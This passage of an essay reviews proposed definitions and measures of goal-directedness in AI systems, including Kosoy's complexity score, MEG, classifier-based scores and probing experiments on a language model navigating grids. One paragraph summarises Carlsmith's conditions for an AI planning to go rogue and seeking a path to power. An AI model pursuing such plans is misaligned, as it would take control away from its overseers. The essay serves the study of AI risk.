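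They illustrate the definition with PlaNet, an AI that learns one model of its current situation, another of how situations change, and a third of how much reward each situation brings. It generates many sequences of actions, uses the second model to predict where each would lead, and the third to estimate the total reward. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. So in this kind of system, the ranking of outcomes, whose source Shimi had asked about, comes from the reward model. This also supports the prediction that if the reward model is wrong, improving the model of how situations change can make things worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

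Most systems don't divide so neatly into parts. Ngo and colleagues also include goals that a single network represents only implicitly, and they say it is an open question how far existing networks of this kind plan towards such goals. This is the same difficulty about explicit representation, but they now present it as a question for researchers to investigate.

They replace self-awareness with situational awareness, the skill of identifying which knowledge about the world applies to oneself and using it to choose actions. It's still a spectrum, but they say researchers can test it through behaviour. An early version of GPT-4 scored 85% on questions about topics such as its architecture and training. These questions test what a model knows about itself, but they mainly care whether it uses that knowledge without prompting. They admit that situational awareness is hard to measure comprehensively.

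They also defend working with ideas that nobody has formalised yet. Researchers can't formally verify what neural networks will do, new behaviours may appear with little warning, and AI is progressing quickly, so the risks could already be severe by the time exact concepts are available. To limit the vagueness, they assume one specific way of training AGI and base their arguments on it.

By 2025 Carlsmith had split planning into two requirements. An AI must be able to plan, and planning must actually drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to plan but produce its output without doing so. The AI must also consider a plan that involves going rogue, so it must understand the world well enough to see a path to power. And it must be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chooses without dropping it for other priorities. This defines "long enough", the phrase Shimi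 and Ngo had settled on for coherence, because the AI must stick to the plan until it is complete.

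## Whether exact definitions and measurements do better

Carlsmith's and Ngo's later definitions are shorter than the original list but are still written in ordinary words. The 2021 reviewers preferred two more formal proposals, one of which, Kosoy's, is purely mathematical. Its meaning is much less open to dispute, but nobody can calculate it for a real system.

### Exact but uncomputable

Kosoy compares how complex a goal is with how complex a policy has to be to pursue it as well as a given policy does. The complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A goal here is a utility function plus a set of beliefs about the world, and odd beliefs add to its complexity. A policy's score for a goal is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well, minus the complexity of the goal. If the goal takes 100 bits and the simplest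 such policy takes 500, the score is 400. A policy's goal-directedness is its highest score across all goals.

This handles Shah's twitching robot well. A utility function that rewards the robot for exactly its own twitches has to describe all of them, which makes it about as complex as the policy, so the robot scores about zero.

But no program can compute the complexity of every input. It would have to run every shorter candidate program, some of which never finish, and no general method can tell which ones. Kosoy also compares the system's beliefs with a standard mixture of every computable hypothesis about the world, and nobody can compute that mixture either. Even a perfect calculation would determine the score only up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

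The score might also be low for systems that plan very thoroughly. A short program that examines every possible continuation would play perfect chess if it had unlimited time, so no player scores many bits for the goal "win at chess". Another version of Kosoy's score also penalises the use of computing time and memory, but then somebody has to decide how heavily to penalise each. According to a comment on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, an overview of Kosoy's research programme, some very agentic programs could also score low on a newer measure of hers, because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple.

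*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), a project that Ngo mentored, argues that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings and proposes an easier one. The definition compares two ways of generating a policy: picking one at random, or picking a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times likelier it is to have come from the second method than the first. Xu and Rivera estimate this by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a 90% probability that a policy came from the second method, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

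In small random worlds, the policies that scored higher tended to keep more options open and to stay put less often. In a taxi-driving game, Xu and Rivera expected the classifier to rate policies produced by tree search, a standard planning method, as more goal-directed than ordinary trained ones, but it rated them about the same, with less confidence. They call these tests inconclusive. People can compute the score, but it isn't clear that it measures what anyone means by goal-directedness.

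### How much does a goal help with prediction?

The other proposal that the reviewers liked was a version of Dennett's intentional stance that uses utility functions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, later worked out a measure of this kind, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict it. The calculation has four steps:

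1. Choose some decisions the system makes and a utility function U that it might be pursuing.
2. Work out how a system pursuing U would behave at each possible level of success. At each level, take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the system.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

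In symbols:

MEG_U(π) = max over p in P of E_π [ Σ_D ( log p(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, P is the set of policies from step 2, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system has when making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π means the average over what the system does.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can move left or right, with a piece of cheese on one side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits. If it goes to the cheese half the time, the score is 0. The paper itself uses natural logarithms, which give smaller numbers for the same behaviour.

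| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Bits | Natural-log units |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues say the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and that it could be given a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. The highest possible score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two options allow up to 10 bits, so a score of 1 bit is perfect for one such choice but poor for ten.

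MEG avoids Shah's problem only if the utility function leaves out the system's own actions. If the utility function can reward the actions themselves, every system that behaves predictably gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. Somebody has to choose which effects of the text to look at instead, such as changes in what the model's users want. If they overlook the effect the model is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

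MEG doesn't measure self-awareness or planning, so AlphaGo would get the same score as a table that listed its moves, like Gleave's. MEG captures part of consequentialism, because a system can't score above zero unless its choices affect the outcome. It also captures part of coherence, because no single utility function predicts a system very well if the system keeps changing its goal. It mostly leaves out flexibility. The score describes behaviour in the situations where somebody measured it, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change when the environment does.

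Whether we can use the score to judge scale depends on which outcomes we choose. We could ask how well a desire for cheese next week explains what the mouse does today. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. So a high score for tomorrow isn't evidence of a long-term goal.

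### Empty grids and second mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes two more awkward cases involving the mouse. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In the other, the mouse is trying to reach a black hole and will end up in it whichever way it goes. MEG gives 0 for the empty grid, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, but 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This seems like a minor fault, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and an empty grid provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

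It's harder to say exactly what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a grid with one piece of cheese, all three goals would lead to the same moves. We could swap in a different kind of cheese and see what the mouse does, but there is always a more specific goal to rule out.

Then the paper adds a second mouse. Both mice smell the cheese, see what the other is doing, and move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and MEG requires a diagram without loops. Game theorists have methods for breaking such loops, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This problem is more serious than the empty grid, because real AI systems act among people and other AIs.

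The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes only how well a system fits the model somebody chose for it. That's true, but it's less damaging than it sounds. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, yet people who agree on that will agree on the speed. Similarly, observers who agree on the goal, the outcomes and the environment will calculate the same MEG, though they can't say how goal-directed the system is independently of those choices. The paper says such measures can be useful if people are open about their assumptions.

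Ngo's list avoids some of these problems. A mouse that imagines several routes and picks the one it expects to lead to cheese is planning, even if there is no cheese. Subjectivity is also a weak objection to his list, since he had already accepted some subjectivity in 2019. But the question of what the mouse wants does affect his scale criterion, because "cheese now" and "never be hungry again" are goals of very different sizes.

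The paper's objections to looking inside systems are a bigger problem for Ngo, who prefers cognitive definitions. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, so a test that detects planning in one network might miss it in another. To show how hard the task is, the paper reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. This is a fairly weak result, because people who look for goals inside a network usually study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, rather than its raw weights.

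### Looking inside a language model

Behavioural scores also have trouble with systems that try and fail, like Ngo's bad chess player. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* mentions one possible remedy, by Everitt and colleagues. They test a system's abilities, work out how well a system with those abilities could perform, and compare that with how well it actually performs.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked at what the system believes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, navigate square grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with obstacles ranging from none to a full maze. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest.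 In full mazes, 66.6% were optimal. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and a key opened it. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example, except that here the prompt stated the goal.

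Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal within a square or two of their true positions, but were poor at finding walls. Arghal and colleagues also worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. So many of the model's mistakes may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a weak tendency to pursue the goal.

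I wouldn't put too much weight on the 57.9%, though. There are only four directions, and often more than one is optimal, so some of the model's mistakes will be optimal on a slightly wrong map by chance. The model's moves also generally fitted the real grid a little better than the decoded one. Changing the activations in a single layer didn't affect what the model did, and Arghal and colleagues had to alter all the layers at once, at particular points in the text, to have any effect. So they haven't shown that the model uses the map they decoded.

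They also looked for plans by training probes to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. Using activations from just before the model output a move, their best probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the model started its written reasoning, the probe got the next move right only 41.5% of the time, but it was better at predicting longer sequences. It got five moves in a row right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. That is some evidence of planning in Ngo's sense, though it doesn't show that the model considered a wide range of plans before choosing one.

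### One trait at a time

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a test that looks much more like Ngo's list. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five properties (purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence) and averages the scores. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and the higher levels begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. They want oversight to increase with the level, and suggest that developers could lower particular scores, for example by giving a system less memory so that it sticks to its plans for less time.

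These levels are precisely defined, but so far they aren't measurable. Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a proposal that still needs validation, and they haven't shown that different raters would give the same scores. Their only example is an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts, which they score at about 3.0. Averaging also has the usual problem that high scores can hide a low one, so a system with no foresight and full marks on everything else gets 3.2, which is level 3. Foresight covers much of Ngo's planning and consequentialism, and temporal commitment resembles his requirement that a system keep its goal for long enough. The test leaves out self-awareness and also scale, since a system can be committed to a very small goal.

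Self-awareness has been hard to assess in other work too. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, January 2025) found the evidence on whether language models have agency and self-awareness "surprisingly inconclusive", though it doesn't cover the models of 2026. The early GPT-4's score on questions about itself is more definite, but Ngo's criterion also requires a model to understand that its own behaviour affects the world.

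Another of Xu and Rivera's experiments comes closest to measuring scale. They reasoned that if only a few situations bring any reward, a system has to look far ahead to reach them. As a rough equivalent of frequent and rare rewards, they trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on feedback about either every word-piece in a text or just one. A classifier could use the models' activations to tell the versions apart, even on a different set of maths problems. But a model that learned from one word-piece at a time needn't have goals about the distant future, so this result is very little evidence about scale as Ngo meant it.

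Coherence is a little easier to test. For example, Arghal and colleagues' useless key shows a second attraction competing with the model's main goal. But the test lasts only a few dozen moves, and Ngo was thinking of systems that stay united behind one plan for much longer. Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming "intentional" from a legal perspective* reports that newer models increasingly show the outward signs from which courts infer intent, such as persistence and adaptation. That fits a trend towards more coherent and flexible systems, but these signs are behavioural and don't show whether anything inside the system is united behind a plan.

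In 2020, Ngo imagined language models with none of the six traits. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't look like one of them. It fetches a key because a door is in the way, and its activations contain some information about its next few moves. Ngo was talking about what was possible, and about models that only answer questions, so this doesn't refute Ngo's view. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a goal and a world to move around in. Developers now often do something similar, adding the long-term memory, planning modules and tools that Chiappetta and Mahari describe. The same language model might therefore score low on Ngo's criteria as a chatbot and much higher as part of an agent.

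None of these studies scores a system on all six traits, and there seems to be no such study elsewhere. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects many existing tests of AI agents but sorts them under five different headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Many of the tests measure skill. One navigation score, for example, gives half marks to a robot that reaches its target by a route twice as long as necessary. The survey distinguishes spatial tasks on the scale of centimetres, metres and kilometres, but a robot that can find its way across a city doesn't necessarily have goals about what happens there. Anyone who wanted to measure scale in Ngo's sense would probably have to invent a test.
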